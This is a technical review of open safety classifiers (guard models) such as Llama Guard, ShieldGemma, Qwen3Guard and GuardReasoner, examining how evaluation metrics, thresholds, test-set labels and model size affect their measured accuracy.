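# Size and accuracy in open safety classifiers: Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and their successors

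## What a guard model does and how its accuracy is measured

A guard model is a classifier, usually a fine-tuned language model, that labels text from a conversation with an AI system as safe or harmful. Companies that run chatbots use guards to check both what the user asks and what the chatbot answers. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) notes that researchers also use guards to score attacks on chatbots and to track how often chatbots refuse. Meta's Llama Guard set the pattern for later guards in December 2023. Several companies and universities have since published guards whose weights anyone can download, with from fewer than 100 million to over 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

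Size matters because a guard has to run on every message, and a smaller guard is cheaper and faster. According to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026), most current guards have between 1 and 9 billion parameters and take on the order of seconds per verdict on an ordinary processor without a graphics card. How much accuracy an operator gives up by choosing a smaller guard depends partly on how accuracy is measured, and the usual measures can be misleading.

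### What goes in and what comes out

A guard's input has up to three parts: a content policy (the written rules that say what counts as harmful), the user's prompt, and sometimes the chatbot's reply. *ShieldGemma* (2024), the paper on Google's guard family of that name, prints the whole instruction. The instruction tells the model it is a policy expert, gives the user's question, and states one principle, such as a ban on hate speech. It then asks whether the question violates the principle and requires an answer that starts with "Yes" or "No". To assess a reply, the instruction also includes the chatbot's answer, and the principle changes slightly: a prompt must neither contain nor seek harmful content, while a chatbot must not generate it. Each run covers one type of harm. For an overall verdict, Google's team takes the highest probability across the types.

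Meta's Llama-Guard-3-1B writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the codes of the violated categories, according to its model card. It has 13 hazard categories by default, and an operator can drop some or write new ones into the input. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), takes no content policy as input; it learned what counts as harmful entirely from its training examples. In *WILDGUARD*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) have it answer three questions at once: whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is a refusal, and whether the reply is harmful. They added the refusal question because harm labels alone don't identify needless refusals. If a user asks how to kill a Python process, a routine programming task, a correct answer and a refusal are both harmless.

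*Shieldstral* (2026) presents a 3B (3-billion-parameter) guard that accepts any yes/no question about a text or an image. A separate line of work drops text generation. *GLiGuard* (2026) instead uses an encoder, a network that processes the whole input at once, to classify prompt safety, reply safety and harm categories in a single pass.

Prompt classification labels the user's request as safe or harmful, and response classification labels the reply, using the request as context. The two labels often differ. For example, when a model refuses a request for bomb-making instructions, the prompt is harmful but the response is safe. A guard that relies on alarming words in the prompt will wrongly flag that refusal as harmful.

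### From token scores to a verdict

A language model does not produce "Yes" or "No" directly. It assigns every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one) a log-likelihood, LL, of coming next. To get a harm probability, the ShieldGemma team keeps the scores of two tokens and discards the rest:

p = exp(LL(Yes)) / (exp(LL(Yes)) + exp(LL(No)))

Suppose LL(Yes) is −0.5 and LL(No) is −1.5. The exponentials are 0.61 and 0.22, so p is 0.61 / 0.83, or about 0.73. The calculation ignores the remaining 0.17 of probability, which the model spread over all other tokens. p depends only on the difference between the two scores, so any pair in which LL(Yes) is higher by 1 gives 0.73. The published ShieldGemma formula also has a temperature T, which divides both scores, and a constant α, which moves p toward one half when the model gives little probability to either token. The reported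 results use T = 1 and α = 0, which reduces the published formula to the one above.

The guard flags an item when the probability p exceeds a threshold. Shieldstral computes the same two-token score and uses a threshold of 0.5. A guard that writes out the more likely of the two words is in effect using 0.5 too. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more safe ones. A guard's error rates therefore depend on the threshold, and a published score usually describes its performance at a single threshold.

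Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, offers a coarse version of this choice. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes three labels, "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe", with "controversial" covering content that reasonable policies treat differently. Controversial items count as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. On one common test set, the same 4B model scores 0.70 in one mode and 0.83 in the other.

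### The metrics

Every metric used to compare guards starts from four counts. True positives (TP) are harmful items that the guard flags, and false negatives (FN) are harmful items that it misses. False positives (FP) are safe items that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are safe items that it lets through. Then:

- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of harmful items that the guard flags
- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of safe items that it wrongly flags
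- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that really are harmful
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two

Most papers report F1, which is closer to the lower of precision and recall, so a guard cannot score well by flagging almost nothing. F1 also depends on the share of test items that are harmful, which matters a great deal when comparing scores.

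A guard's F1 score depends on the share of test items that are harmful, even if its error rates on harmful and safe items stay the same. For example, a guard with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate might be tested on 200 items, half of them harmful. It would flag 90 of the 100 harmful items and 10 of the 100 safe ones, so precision, recall and F1 would all be 0.90. If only a tenth of the 200 items were harmful, it would flag 18 of the 20 harmful items and 18 of the 180 safe ones. Precision would drop to 0.50 and F1 to 0.64. If one item in a hundred were harmful, which may be closer to ordinary traffic, F1 would be 0.15.

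In general, with recall r, false positive rate f and a harmful share h:

F1 = 2hr / (h(1 + r) + (1 − h)f)

Real guards perform similarly to this example. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guards on material from reasoning models, in which 57% of the prompts were unsafe. The 8B version of PolyGuard, a multilingual guard, missed 9.6% of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9.1% of the safe ones, for an F1 of 0.91. By the formula, the same error rates would give an F1 of about 0.66 if only 10% of the prompts were unsafe.

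F1 also doesn't show whether a guard more often flags safe items or misses unsafe ones. In the same tests, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 2 wrongly flagged safe items at much higher rates than they missed unsafe ones, while WildGuard and Llama Guard 4 did the opposite. Recall and the false positive rate together show both kinds of error, and neither depends on the mix of safe and unsafe items. Meta reports the false positive rate alongside F1, which is better than F1 alone, but most comparisons report only F1.

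AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, removes the dependence on one threshold. One moves the threshold from high to low, records precision and recall at each step, and adds up precision weighted by the gain in recall:

AUPRC = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

A guard that ranks every harmful item above every safe one has an AUPRC of 1. A guard that assigns scores at random gets roughly the fraction of items in the test set that are harmful, so AUPRC, like F1, can't be compared across sets where that fraction differs. *ShieldGemma* reports AUPRC together with "optimal F1", the best F1 that any threshold achieves on the test set. Optimal F1 is somewhat generous because an operator has to fix the threshold before the traffic arrives, and because the paper lists it beside results for guards that output only a label and so have no threshold to choose.

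### The test sets

Eight datasets recur in comparisons of guard models. The counts below are for the versions Rao and colleagues used, except for Aegis 2.0, which appeared later.

- OpenAI Moderation: 1,680 texts, 31% of them harmful, in eight categories such as hate and self-harm. The texts come from web pages, so they do not look much like chatbot prompts.
- ToxicChat: 2,853 real requests from users of a public chatbot demo, with human labels. Only 13% are harmful.
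- HarmBench: 239 harmful prompts, originally written to test whether chatbots resist attack, and a separate set of 602 prompts with replies, 45% of the replies harmful.
- WildGuardTest: 1,725 synthetic prompts with replies, each with labels from three annotators. Many prompts are adversarial, meaning that they disguise the request behind role-play or similar tricks.
- BeaverTails: 3,021 replies, sampled from a larger test set, by an early 7B chatbot to provocative questions. Human annotators marked 57% as harmful, across 14 categories.
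- SafeRLHF: 1,000 prompts from the same source as BeaverTails, each with one safe and one unsafe reply. The prompt gives nothing away, so the guard has to judge the reply.
- XSTest: questions built to expose exaggerated caution, many of them harmless but alarming in their wording. Rao and colleagues added 446 model replies. Their table lists 368 of these as benign and 78 as harmful; their text has the two numbers the other way round, but the table fits the purpose of the set better.
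- Aegis 2.0: the successor to a smaller set of 359 prompts called Aegis, with labels for both prompts and replies. The two are easy to confuse in results tables.

F1 scores on these sets depend partly on the mix of harmful and safe items. The HarmBench prompts include no safe items, so precision is always perfect and F1 depends only on recall. The first Llama Guard's F1 of 0.67 on them means that it caught about half of the harmful prompts. A guard that flagged everything would score 1.0. On SafeRLHF, where exactly half the replies are harmful, flagging everything earns an F1 of 0.67, which is higher than the 0.64 that Rao and colleagues report for WildGuard.

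On WildGuardTest, WildGuard has an F1 of 0.89 on prompts and 0.75 on replies. Replies may be harder to judge, but the gap in F1 is not evidence by itself that the guard makes more mistakes on them. The share of harmful examples also differs, at 46% of prompts and 17% of replies, and the imaginary guard with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate would score the same 0.89 and 0.75 on those two mixes.

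Disagreement among annotators also limits how precisely a guard's accuracy can be measured. On WildGuardTest, the three annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.55 on whether a prompt was harmful and 0.50 on whether a reply was. Rao and colleagues settled disagreements by majority vote and checked doubtful labels by hand, but when annotators disagree this much, a difference of a point or two between guards is hard to interpret.

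### Open guards and their sizes

The table lists the main families with downloadable weights. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) introduced the most recent of them.

| Family | Maker | Date | Sizes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 1 | Meta | December 2023 | 7B |
| Llama Guard 2 | Meta | April 2024 | 8B |
| Llama Guard 3 (text versions) | Meta | July and September 2024 | 1B, 8B |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | April 2025 | 12B |
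| WildGuard | Ai2 | June 2024 | 7B |
| ShieldGemma | Google | July 2024 | 2B, 9B, 27B |
| Granite Guardian (first release) | IBM | 2024 | 2B, 8B |
| GuardReasoner | National University of Singapore | January 2025 | 1B, 3B, 8B |
| PolyGuard | Carnegie Mellon University and others | 2025 | 0.5B, 7B, 8B |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | NVIDIA | 2025 | 8B |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | October 2025 | 0.6B, 4B, 8B |
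| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | October 2025 | 20B, 120B |
| YuFeng-XGuard | Alibaba | January 2026 | 0.6B, 8B |

Newer work has mostly focused on small models, including Shieldstral and GLiGuard. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) describes a family of compact encoders. *UniGuard* (2026) compares a 0.6B guard with models of up to 8B, after converting every guard's labels to either safe or unsafe.

A size ablation compares models with different parameter counts while keeping the training recipe as fixed as possible. ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard are the obvious candidates because each comes in several sizes. The four generations of Llama Guard are unsuitable because Meta changed the base model and the training data along with the size. WildGuard came only in a 7B version, so it can serve as a common point of reference but cannot show how a larger or smaller version would perform. Rao and colleagues trained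 WildGuard on six different base models, and F1 on the WildGuardTest prompts stayed between 0.88 and 0.90, but all six had about 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Besides filtering, guards can supply reward signals, the scores that reinforcement learning trains a model to raise by making high-scoring replies more likely. A guard might suit this role because it can score any number of replies without a human rater, and the Qwen team has used Qwen3Guard's verdicts to train a 4B chat model this way.

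## Accuracy when one training recipe is run at several sizes

Google, Alibaba, IBM, OpenAI and a group at the National University of Singapore have each trained safety classifiers of several sizes with one recipe. In the developers' own English tests, the largest model in a family usually has an F1 score less than 0.04 above that of the smallest. The exception is IBM's Granite Guardian, whose 8B version scores 0.15 higher than its 2B version on average across three sets of prompts.

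### From 2B to 27B on the same examples

ShieldGemma is close to an ideal test of the effect of model size, because Google fine-tuned the 2B, 9B and 27B versions of its Gemma 2 chat model on the same 10,500 examples, with the same instructions, batch size, learning rate and number of training steps.

Most of the examples are synthetic. The team had language models write about 120,000 prompts and prompt-reply pairs, added 14,000 from a public collection of conversations with chatbots, and cut the pool to 15,000. It mostly kept examples that an earlier Gemma model gave a harm probability near 0.5, so that human raters would not spend time on easy cases. Three raters labelled each example, and the team used the majority label. It trained on 10,500 of the examples and kept 4,500 for its own tests of prompt and response classification.

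Each cell below gives optimal F1 and then AUPRC, from *ShieldGemma*.

| Test set | 2B | 9B | 27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's own prompts | 0.825 / 0.887 | 0.828 / 0.894 | 0.830 / 0.883 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.812 / 0.887 | 0.821 / 0.907 | 0.805 / 0.886 |
| ToxicChat | 0.704 / 0.778 | 0.694 / 0.782 | 0.729 / 0.811 |
| Google's own replies | 0.743 / 0.802 | 0.753 / 0.817 | 0.758 / 0.806 |

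On the two outside sets, OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat, the 9B guard's average AUPRC is 1.2 points above the 2B guard's. Google's team reports a 1.7-point gain for the 27B guard over the 2B guard, although the rounded scores in the table give 1.6. All of the 27B gain comes from ToxicChat. On OpenAI Moderation and Google's own prompts, the 27B guard has a slightly lower AUPRC than the 2B guard, and going from 9B to 27B lowers AUPRC on three of the four sets. Optimal F1 results are similar, with no average gain at 9B on the outside sets and a gain of about one point at 27B. Each size has only one trained model, so differences this small could easily come from chance in training.

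The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (October 2025) retests the two larger versions on seven sets of prompts and seven of replies. The 9B and 27B guards average an F1 of 0.704 and 0.700 on prompts, and 0.622 and 0.659 on replies. The gain on replies is bigger than any in Google's own results, but it is uneven. The 27B guard scores 8.4 points higher on SafeRLHF and 6.9 higher on a set of reasoning traces, but 3.3 lower on XSTest. These are ordinary F1 scores at one threshold, so some of the gain could arise simply because the 27B guard flags more replies at that threshold. That would raise its score on sets where both guards miss a lot of harm.

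### Thresholds can look like size effects

*GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example of how a single threshold can mislead. It reports average F1 scores of 0.09 for ShieldGemma 2B and 0.69 for ShieldGemma 9B across six sets of prompts. The 2B guard's low score probably comes from the threshold or the format of the instruction. It scored 0.07 on ToxicChat in this paper, but Google's team got 0.70 from the same guard on the same set with the best threshold. Flagging every ToxicChat prompt would earn only about 0.23, so a guard that can reach 0.70 must rank most harmful requests above most safe ones.

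A third test supports this reading. In *Granite Guardian*, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) ran all three ShieldGemma sizes on a pool of public test sets, using only ShieldGemma's "dangerous content" policy and a threshold of 0.5. The F1 scores were 0.42, 0.40 and 0.44, from smallest to largest. They were low because every version missed more than 70% of the harmful items, which is unsurprising for a guard instructed to look for one type of harm. The paper also reports AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. AUC does not depend on a threshold or on the mix of harmful and safe items. It was 0.748 at 2B, 0.753 at 9B and 0.772 at 27B, a gain of 2.4 points with over thirteen times as many parameters.

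Qwen3Guard makes the threshold problem easier to study because it comes with two settings. The Qwen team fine-tuned its 0.6B, 4B and 8B chat models on more than 1.19 million examples, over a hundred times as many as Google used, although only 22% are in English. To keep the guards from reacting to surface wording, the team paired some unsafe prompts with safe ones of the same form, such as questions about making a bomb and making a cake. Several larger Qwen models, with up to 235 billion parameters, then voted on the labels. The resulting labels had an F1 above 0.9 on a validation set labeled by humans.

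The "controversial" label comes from disagreement between models. The team split the training data into halves A and B. On A, it trained a strict guard and a permissive one, using different proportions of safe and unsafe examples. Both guards then labelled B, and the team marked items as controversial where they disagreed. It then swapped the halves to label A. The report is inconsistent about which mix produces which guard. In an early experiment, extra safe examples made a guard more permissive, but the method description assigns them to the strict guard. Finally, the team trained a 32B teacher model on each half to correct the labels in the other.

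The Qwen team's published English averages take the higher score on each test set from strict mode (controversial counts as unsafe) or loose mode. The table below adds averages that use the same mode for every set, calculated from the individual scores.

| Average F1, English | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts, better mode per set | 0.881 | 0.893 | 0.900 |
| Prompts, strict | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.862 |
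| Prompts, loose | 0.846 | 0.862 | 0.863 |
| Replies, better mode per set | 0.820 | 0.837 | 0.839 |
| Replies, strict | 0.816 | 0.836 | 0.836 |
| Replies, loose | 0.811 | 0.818 | 0.824 |

Going from 0.6B to 8B adds about 1.5 points on prompts in strict mode and 1.7 in loose mode. On replies, it adds 2.0 points in strict mode and 1.3 in loose mode. The 4B and 8B guards tie on replies in strict mode.

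Choosing the better mode for each set adds more than three points to the prompt averages at every size, about twice what the extra parameters add. However, an operator can make this choice only after seeing how someone else labelled the traffic. On ToxicChat, the 0.6B guard scores 0.777 in loose mode and the 8B guard scores 0.689 in strict mode, so picking the wrong mode lowers the score more than picking the smallest guard.

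The 4B guard's strict F1 on the WildGuardTest prompts is uncertain, because it is 0.856 in the main results and 0.884 in a later comparison of the same guard before and after label correction. The higher figure would raise the 4B guard's strict prompt average to 0.860, only 0.2 points behind the 8B guard. These small gaps are specific to English, and the 0.6B guard falls further behind in some other languages.

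### Guards that reason before they answer

So far, there is only weak evidence that size matters more for guards that have to explain their decisions, even though small models tend to reason less well.

GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Liu and colleagues collected 127,544 labelled examples from the training sets of WildGuard, Aegis, BeaverTails and ToxicChat. They gave GPT-4o each example with its correct labels and asked it to write out the reasoning, which averaged 3.6 steps. They then fine-tuned Llama models with 1B, 3B and 8B parameters to produce the reasoning and the labels.

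After this fine-tuning, the 1B, 3B and 8B guards had average F1 scores of 0.786, 0.800 and 0.804 on prompts, and 0.785, 0.793 and 0.800 on replies. The largest guard scored 1.8 points higher than the smallest on prompts and 1.6 points higher on replies, a gap much like Qwen3Guard's.

Each guard then went through preference training. It answered the training examples several times, and it was trained to prefer its correct answers on the examples it got right only some of the time, with more weight on those it usually got wrong. The final scores were 0.777, 0.808 and 0.811 on prompts, and 0.791, 0.808 and 0.812 on replies, which widened the gaps to 3.4 and 2.2 points. But the recipe was no longer the same at every size, because the hard examples came partly from each guard's own mistakes. The 1B guard trained on 23,000 pairs of answers and the larger two on about 15,000 each. The scores after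 fine-tuning alone are therefore the better measure of the effect of size.

About three quarters of the final gap on prompts comes from ToxicChat, where the 8B guard leads the 1B guard by 6.4 points. ToxicChat supplies 41% of the test prompts, and the average weights each set by its number of items. On the third task, detecting refusals, the 3B guard scored lowest, at 0.860, compared with 0.885 for the 1B guard and 0.900 for the 8B guard.

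For comparison, the authors also trained guards of all three sizes on the same four source datasets without any reasoning. Average F1 on prompts was 0.707 at 1B, 0.781 at 3B and 0.661 at 8B. On replies, the 3B guard scored lowest, at 0.668, more than ten points below the other two. The scores don't consistently rise or fall with size. They suggest that a single bad training run can lower a guard's score by more than the difference between a 1B and an 8B guard, which is a good reason to distrust gaps of a point or two in every family discussed here.

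Reasoning also removes some of the speed advantage of a small guard. On one H100, a data-centre graphics card, the 1B guard took 27 milliseconds per query with reasoning. The 8B guard took 36 milliseconds with reasoning and 14 without.

*GuardReasoner-VL* (Liu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to guards that also process images, with 3B and 7B parameters. On text prompts, the 3B guard averages 0.788 and the 7B guard 0.799. Before guard training, the general-purpose models they started from scored 0.515 and 0.580 on the same prompts. Training raised both scores by more than 20 points and cut the gap between them from 6.6 points to 1.1.

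OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard has the largest versions, at 20B and 120B. An operator writes a content policy, and the guard reasons about whether the text breaks it. According to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), both versions have an F1 of 0.829 on the OpenAI Moderation set. On ToxicChat, the 20B version scores slightly higher, at 0.799 against 0.793 for the 120B version.

OpenAI also ran a harder internal test that gives the guard several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if the labels for every policy are right. The 20B version scored 43.6% and the 120B version 46.3%. Both scores left plenty of room for improvement, yet six times as many parameters added only 2.7 percentage points. OpenAI does not say how many items the test has, so it is hard to tell whether even this difference is real. Guard training made a much bigger difference, as the ordinary gpt-oss models of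 the same sizes scored 32.1% and 32.5%.

### Granite Guardian's larger gap on prompts

Padhi and colleagues fine-tuned IBM's Granite 3.0 chat models at 2B and 8B on a mix of human-labelled and synthetic examples. They trained for up to seven passes over the data and kept the version with the lowest error on a validation set. The first three rows of the table cover sets of prompts, and the next three cover sets of replies. The last row pools these sets with a few others.

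| Test set | F1, 2B | F1, 8B | AUC, 2B | AUC, 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aegis | 0.842 | 0.874 | 0.844 | 0.924 |
| ToxicChat | 0.368 | 0.649 | 0.865 | 0.940 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.603 | 0.745 | 0.836 | 0.918 |
| BeaverTails | 0.757 | 0.776 | 0.873 | 0.895 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.771 | 0.780 | 0.834 | 0.846 |
| XSTest replies | 0.817 | 0.849 | 0.974 | 0.979 |
| All sets pooled | 0.674 | 0.758 | 0.782 | 0.871 |

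A badly chosen threshold can't explain this gap, because AUC rises by about eight points on all three sets of prompts. On replies, AUC rises by 0.5 to 2.2 points and average F1 by about two points, similar to the F1 gains for Qwen3Guard and GuardReasoner. So Granite Guardian differs from the other families only on prompts.

The 2B guard performs worse than the 8B guard mainly because it raises more false alarms. Over the pooled sets, the two guards catch nearly the same share of harmful items (recall is 0.747 at 2B and 0.735 at 8B), but precision is 0.614 at 2B and 0.781 at 8B, so the 2B guard wrongly flags about 2.3 times as many safe items.

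False alarms lower F1 especially sharply on ToxicChat, where only 13% of the prompts are harmful. By the formula in the previous section, the F1 of a guard with 80% recall on ToxicChat would rise from about 0.75 to 0.80 if its false positive rate fell from 5% to 3%. This probably helps to explain why ToxicChat shows the largest gain from size in Qwen3Guard and GuardReasoner, and why it accounts for all of ShieldGemma's gain on outside benchmarks at 27B.

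It isn't clear why Granite Guardian's scores vary so much more with size. IBM's team deliberately chose test sets unlike the model's training data, but two of ShieldGemma's test sets were also unfamiliar, and its scores hardly changed with size. Granite Guardian also has a broader task than the other guards. Besides harm, it looks for attempts to manipulate a chatbot and for answers that don't match their source documents, and a 2B model may not have the capacity for all of this. The 2B base model may also have been a weak starting point. Padhi and colleagues did not run experiments to separate these explanations.

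### Why the other curves are flat

Easy test sets explain very little of the similarity in scores across sizes. Two sets are too easy to show a difference, since even the 0.6B version of Qwen3Guard scores about 0.99 in strict mode on HarmBench prompts and on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 plainly harmful prompts. But leaving out both barely changes the result. The gain from 0.6B to 8B on the remaining five sets of prompts is 1.8 points in strict mode, compared with 1.5 on all seven, and 1.5 points in loose mode, compared with 1.7. Scores on SafeRLHF, OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat are well below the maximum. Google's own test items came from a pool selected to be hard for an earlier model, and the three sizes of ShieldGemma still score almost the same on them.

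Wrong labels in the test sets are a more serious candidate. Suppose a guard's true accuracy is a, and a random share e of the labels is wrong. For a yes/no question, the guard gets credit when it and the label are both right or both wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

If a fraction e of the test labels are wrong at random, the measured accuracy gap between two guards is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2e. With 10% of the labels wrong, a true gap of five points would appear as four. Random label errors flatten the curve of accuracy against size, but only a very high error rate would hide a large effect of size.

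To try to correct the labels, Liu and colleagues took cases where their guard disagreed with the original label, showed three annotators the guard's verdict and reasoning, and asked them to label the items again. With the new labels, average F1 on prompts rose to 0.838 at 1B, 0.869 at 3B and 0.899 at 8B. The gap between 1B and 8B grew from 3.4 points to 6.1 on prompts and from 2.2 to 3.3 on replies.

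This is the best evidence that noisy labels hide an effect of size, but the procedure favours the guard whose mistakes the annotators reviewed. Wrong labels that agreed with that guard stayed in place, and the annotators saw its reasoning before they decided. The reviewed mistakes were probably those of the 8B guard, since the paper presents the review as a case study of that version. If so, the corrections would widen its lead even if it were no better than the others. The change is also suspiciously large. For random errors to shrink a gap from 6.1 points to 3.4, roughly a fifth of the original labels would have to be wrong (this estimate uses a formula for accuracy, so it is only approximate for F1). Some of the corrections are surely right, because they also raised the scores of unrelated models. GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning gained 3.3 points and Llama Guard 3 8B gained 0.9. A fair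 test would have annotators check a random sample of items without seeing any guard's answer.

Many disagreements with the labels are differences of content policy, which a bigger guard cannot resolve. ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation have permissive labels, while Aegis has strict ones. When the Qwen team trained its 4B guard without the controversial label, it scored 0.711 on ToxicChat and 0.702 on OpenAI Moderation. With the label and in loose mode, it scored 0.809 and 0.802. Matching the test set's policy thus raised the scores by about ten points, while increasing the guard's size from 0.6B to 8B in loose mode raised them by 5.1 and 3.7 points. Loose mode is the wrong choice for Aegis's strict labels, and F1 there falls slightly as the guard grows, from 0.769 to 0.763 to 0.760. A larger guard will not score better by applying the wrong policy more consistently. The Qwen team finds that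 policies differ more on prompts than on replies, perhaps because some dataset makers let borderline questions through and rely on the chatbot to answer them safely.

Another possibility is that the larger guards had too little training data to use their capacity. This could be true of ShieldGemma, with its 10,500 examples, but Qwen3Guard's scores are about as flat with more than a million. GuardReasoner offers a more direct test. Liu and colleagues trained each size on four amounts of data, with these average F1 scores on prompts after fine-tuning:

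| Training data | Examples | 1B | 3B | 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without BeaverTails | 100,358 | 0.761 | 0.777 | 0.778 |
| Without Aegis | 116,746 | 0.785 | 0.792 | 0.802 |
| Without ToxicChat | 124,743 | 0.782 | 0.795 | 0.801 |
| All four sources | 127,544 | 0.786 | 0.800 | 0.804 |

The paper presents these as increasing amounts of data, but the totals exactly match what remains when one source is left out at a time, so the kind of data also changes. If the 8B guard were short of data, its lead should grow as examples are added, but it stays between 1.7 and 1.9 points in every row. The range of dataset sizes is narrow, and a tenfold increase might give a different result. Still, the 1B guard trained on all four sources does better than the 8B guard trained without BeaverTails. OpenAI similarly says that its own much larger guards can still do worse than classifiers trained on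 tens of thousands of good labels.

Most of the results fit the explanation that guard training teaches small models most of what they lacked. General-purpose models of different sizes differ in how well they judge harm, and training on a large set of labelled examples then brings them close together, as it did for the 3B and 7B versions of GuardReasoner-VL. OpenAI's internal test is a possible counterexample, because guard training widened the gap between the 20B and 120B models on that test from 0.4 to 2.7 percentage points. The test requires a guard to apply several written policies at once, and learning the habits of one set of annotators is less useful for that task.

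## Why size does not rank guards from different makers

Accuracy differs far more between guards from different makers than between sizes within one family, and parameter count is a poor guide to which maker's guard does better. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), a workshop paper at the ICLR machine-learning conference, tested 14 open guards with 110 million to 20 billion parameters on 79,331 English prompts. The 4B version of Qwen3Guard caught 84% of the harmful prompts, while the 12B Llama Guard 4 caught 33% and the 20B gpt-oss-safeguard caught 25%. The paper concludes that larger guards are not safer, which may be true, but the benchmark is weak evidence for it.

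### The 14-guard benchmark

The table lists the guards by recall, as the paper does. The false positive rates are calculated from the paper's other published figures. The last column gives the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely a guard's verdicts match the labels. It is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when they always agree.

| Guard | Size | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | MCC |
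| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard | 4B | 0.840 | 0.46 | 0.756 | 0.400 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 8B | 0.773 | 0.31 | 0.761 | 0.462 |
| WildGuard | 7B | 0.738 | 0.33 | 0.734 | 0.407 |
| MD-Judge | 7B | 0.709 | 0.31 | 0.720 | 0.394 |
| Granite Guardian | 8B | 0.688 | 0.25 | 0.726 | 0.435 |
| DynaGuard | 8B | 0.666 | 0.24 | 0.715 | 0.427 |
| DuoGuard | 0.5B | 0.636 | 0.24 | 0.693 | 0.395 |
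| EthicalEye | 270M | 0.603 | 0.36 | 0.635 | 0.244 |
| PoliteGuard | 110M | 0.587 | 0.54 | 0.578 | 0.050 |
| GuardReasoner | 3B | 0.511 | 0.22 | 0.604 | 0.292 |
| ShieldGemma | 2B | 0.455 | 0.12 | 0.586 | 0.364 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 0.333 | 0.11 | 0.468 | 0.264 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20B | 0.249 | 0.07 | 0.380 | 0.235 |
| MetaHateBERT | 110M | 0.158 | 0.10 | 0.254 | 0.084 |

Some entries should be read with caution. The paper lists DynaGuard as 8B, but according to its appendix, the version tested was 4B. GuardReasoner was prompted for a one-word verdict, although its makers trained it to reason before answering.

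Harsh and colleagues report a negligible positive correlation between recall and the logarithm of the parameter count (r = 0.21, p = 0.48), although they write of an "inverse correlation" between size and detection. With only 14 guards, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.36 to 0.67, so the data are compatible with either a moderate disadvantage or a strong advantage for larger guards.

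Even the sign of the correlation between size and recall depends on three small classifiers built for narrower tasks. EthicalEye detects toxic language, PoliteGuard rates politeness, and MetaHateBERT detects hate speech. Without them, the correlation across the other 11 guards is −0.23. With MCC instead of recall, the correlation is 0.67 for all 14 guards and −0.24 for the 11. The correlation changes too much with the metric and with the three doubtful entries to support a conclusion about size in either direction.

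Recall alone is also a bad basis for a ranking, because a program that flags everything has a recall of 1.0. In this benchmark, 54.7% of the items are harmful, so that program would have a precision of 0.547 and an F1 of about 0.71 (2 × 0.547 / 1.547). Only six of the 14 guards have a higher F1. Qwen3Guard is one of the six, but it flags 46% of the safe items. By MCC it drops from first place to fifth, barely ahead of DuoGuard, which has an eighth as many parameters.

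Qwen3Guard's first place also depends on counting its "controversial" label as unsafe. Counting it as safe would move the same 4B model most of the way down the ranking, to tenth place, with a recall of 0.47 and a false positive rate of 7%.

Qwen3Guard's lower setting allows a fairer comparison with gpt-oss-safeguard, because both have a false positive rate of 7%. Qwen3Guard catches 47% of the harmful items and gpt-oss-safeguard catches 25%. ShieldGemma 2B and Llama Guard 4 also have similar false positive rates, 12% and 11%, and they catch 45% and 33% of the harmful items. The smaller guard in each pair therefore matches the benchmark's labels better, but it is much less clear that those labels measure what a guard is meant to do.

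### What the benchmark's labels measure

About 85% of the items, including every safe one, come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text split into prompts and continuations. BeaverTails, HarmBench and StrongREJECT (a set of forbidden requests) contribute only harmful items. The RealToxicityPrompts labels are based on scores from Perspective, an automatic toxicity scorer. An item is labelled unsafe if, for any of seven kinds of toxicity, the average of its prompt and continuation scores exceeds 0.5.

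Moving the cut from 0.4 to 0.6 changes the labels of 37,513 items, more than half of the collection. Harsh and colleagues justify 0.5 partly by saying that F1 peaks there, but in their own results F1 peaks at 0.4 for each of the five guards with the highest recall. A peak in F1 is also a poor reason to choose a cut, because F1 tends to rise with the share of items labelled harmful, and lowering the cut from 0.5 to 0.4 raises that share from 55% to 79%. Harsh and colleagues find that Qwen3Guard has the highest recall at every cut from 0.3 to 0.7, but this can't correct for a scorer that measures the wrong thing.

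The paper also says it evaluates only prompts. If so, half of each toxicity average came from a continuation that the guards never received. The BeaverTails labels would have a similar problem, because the annotators judged replies.

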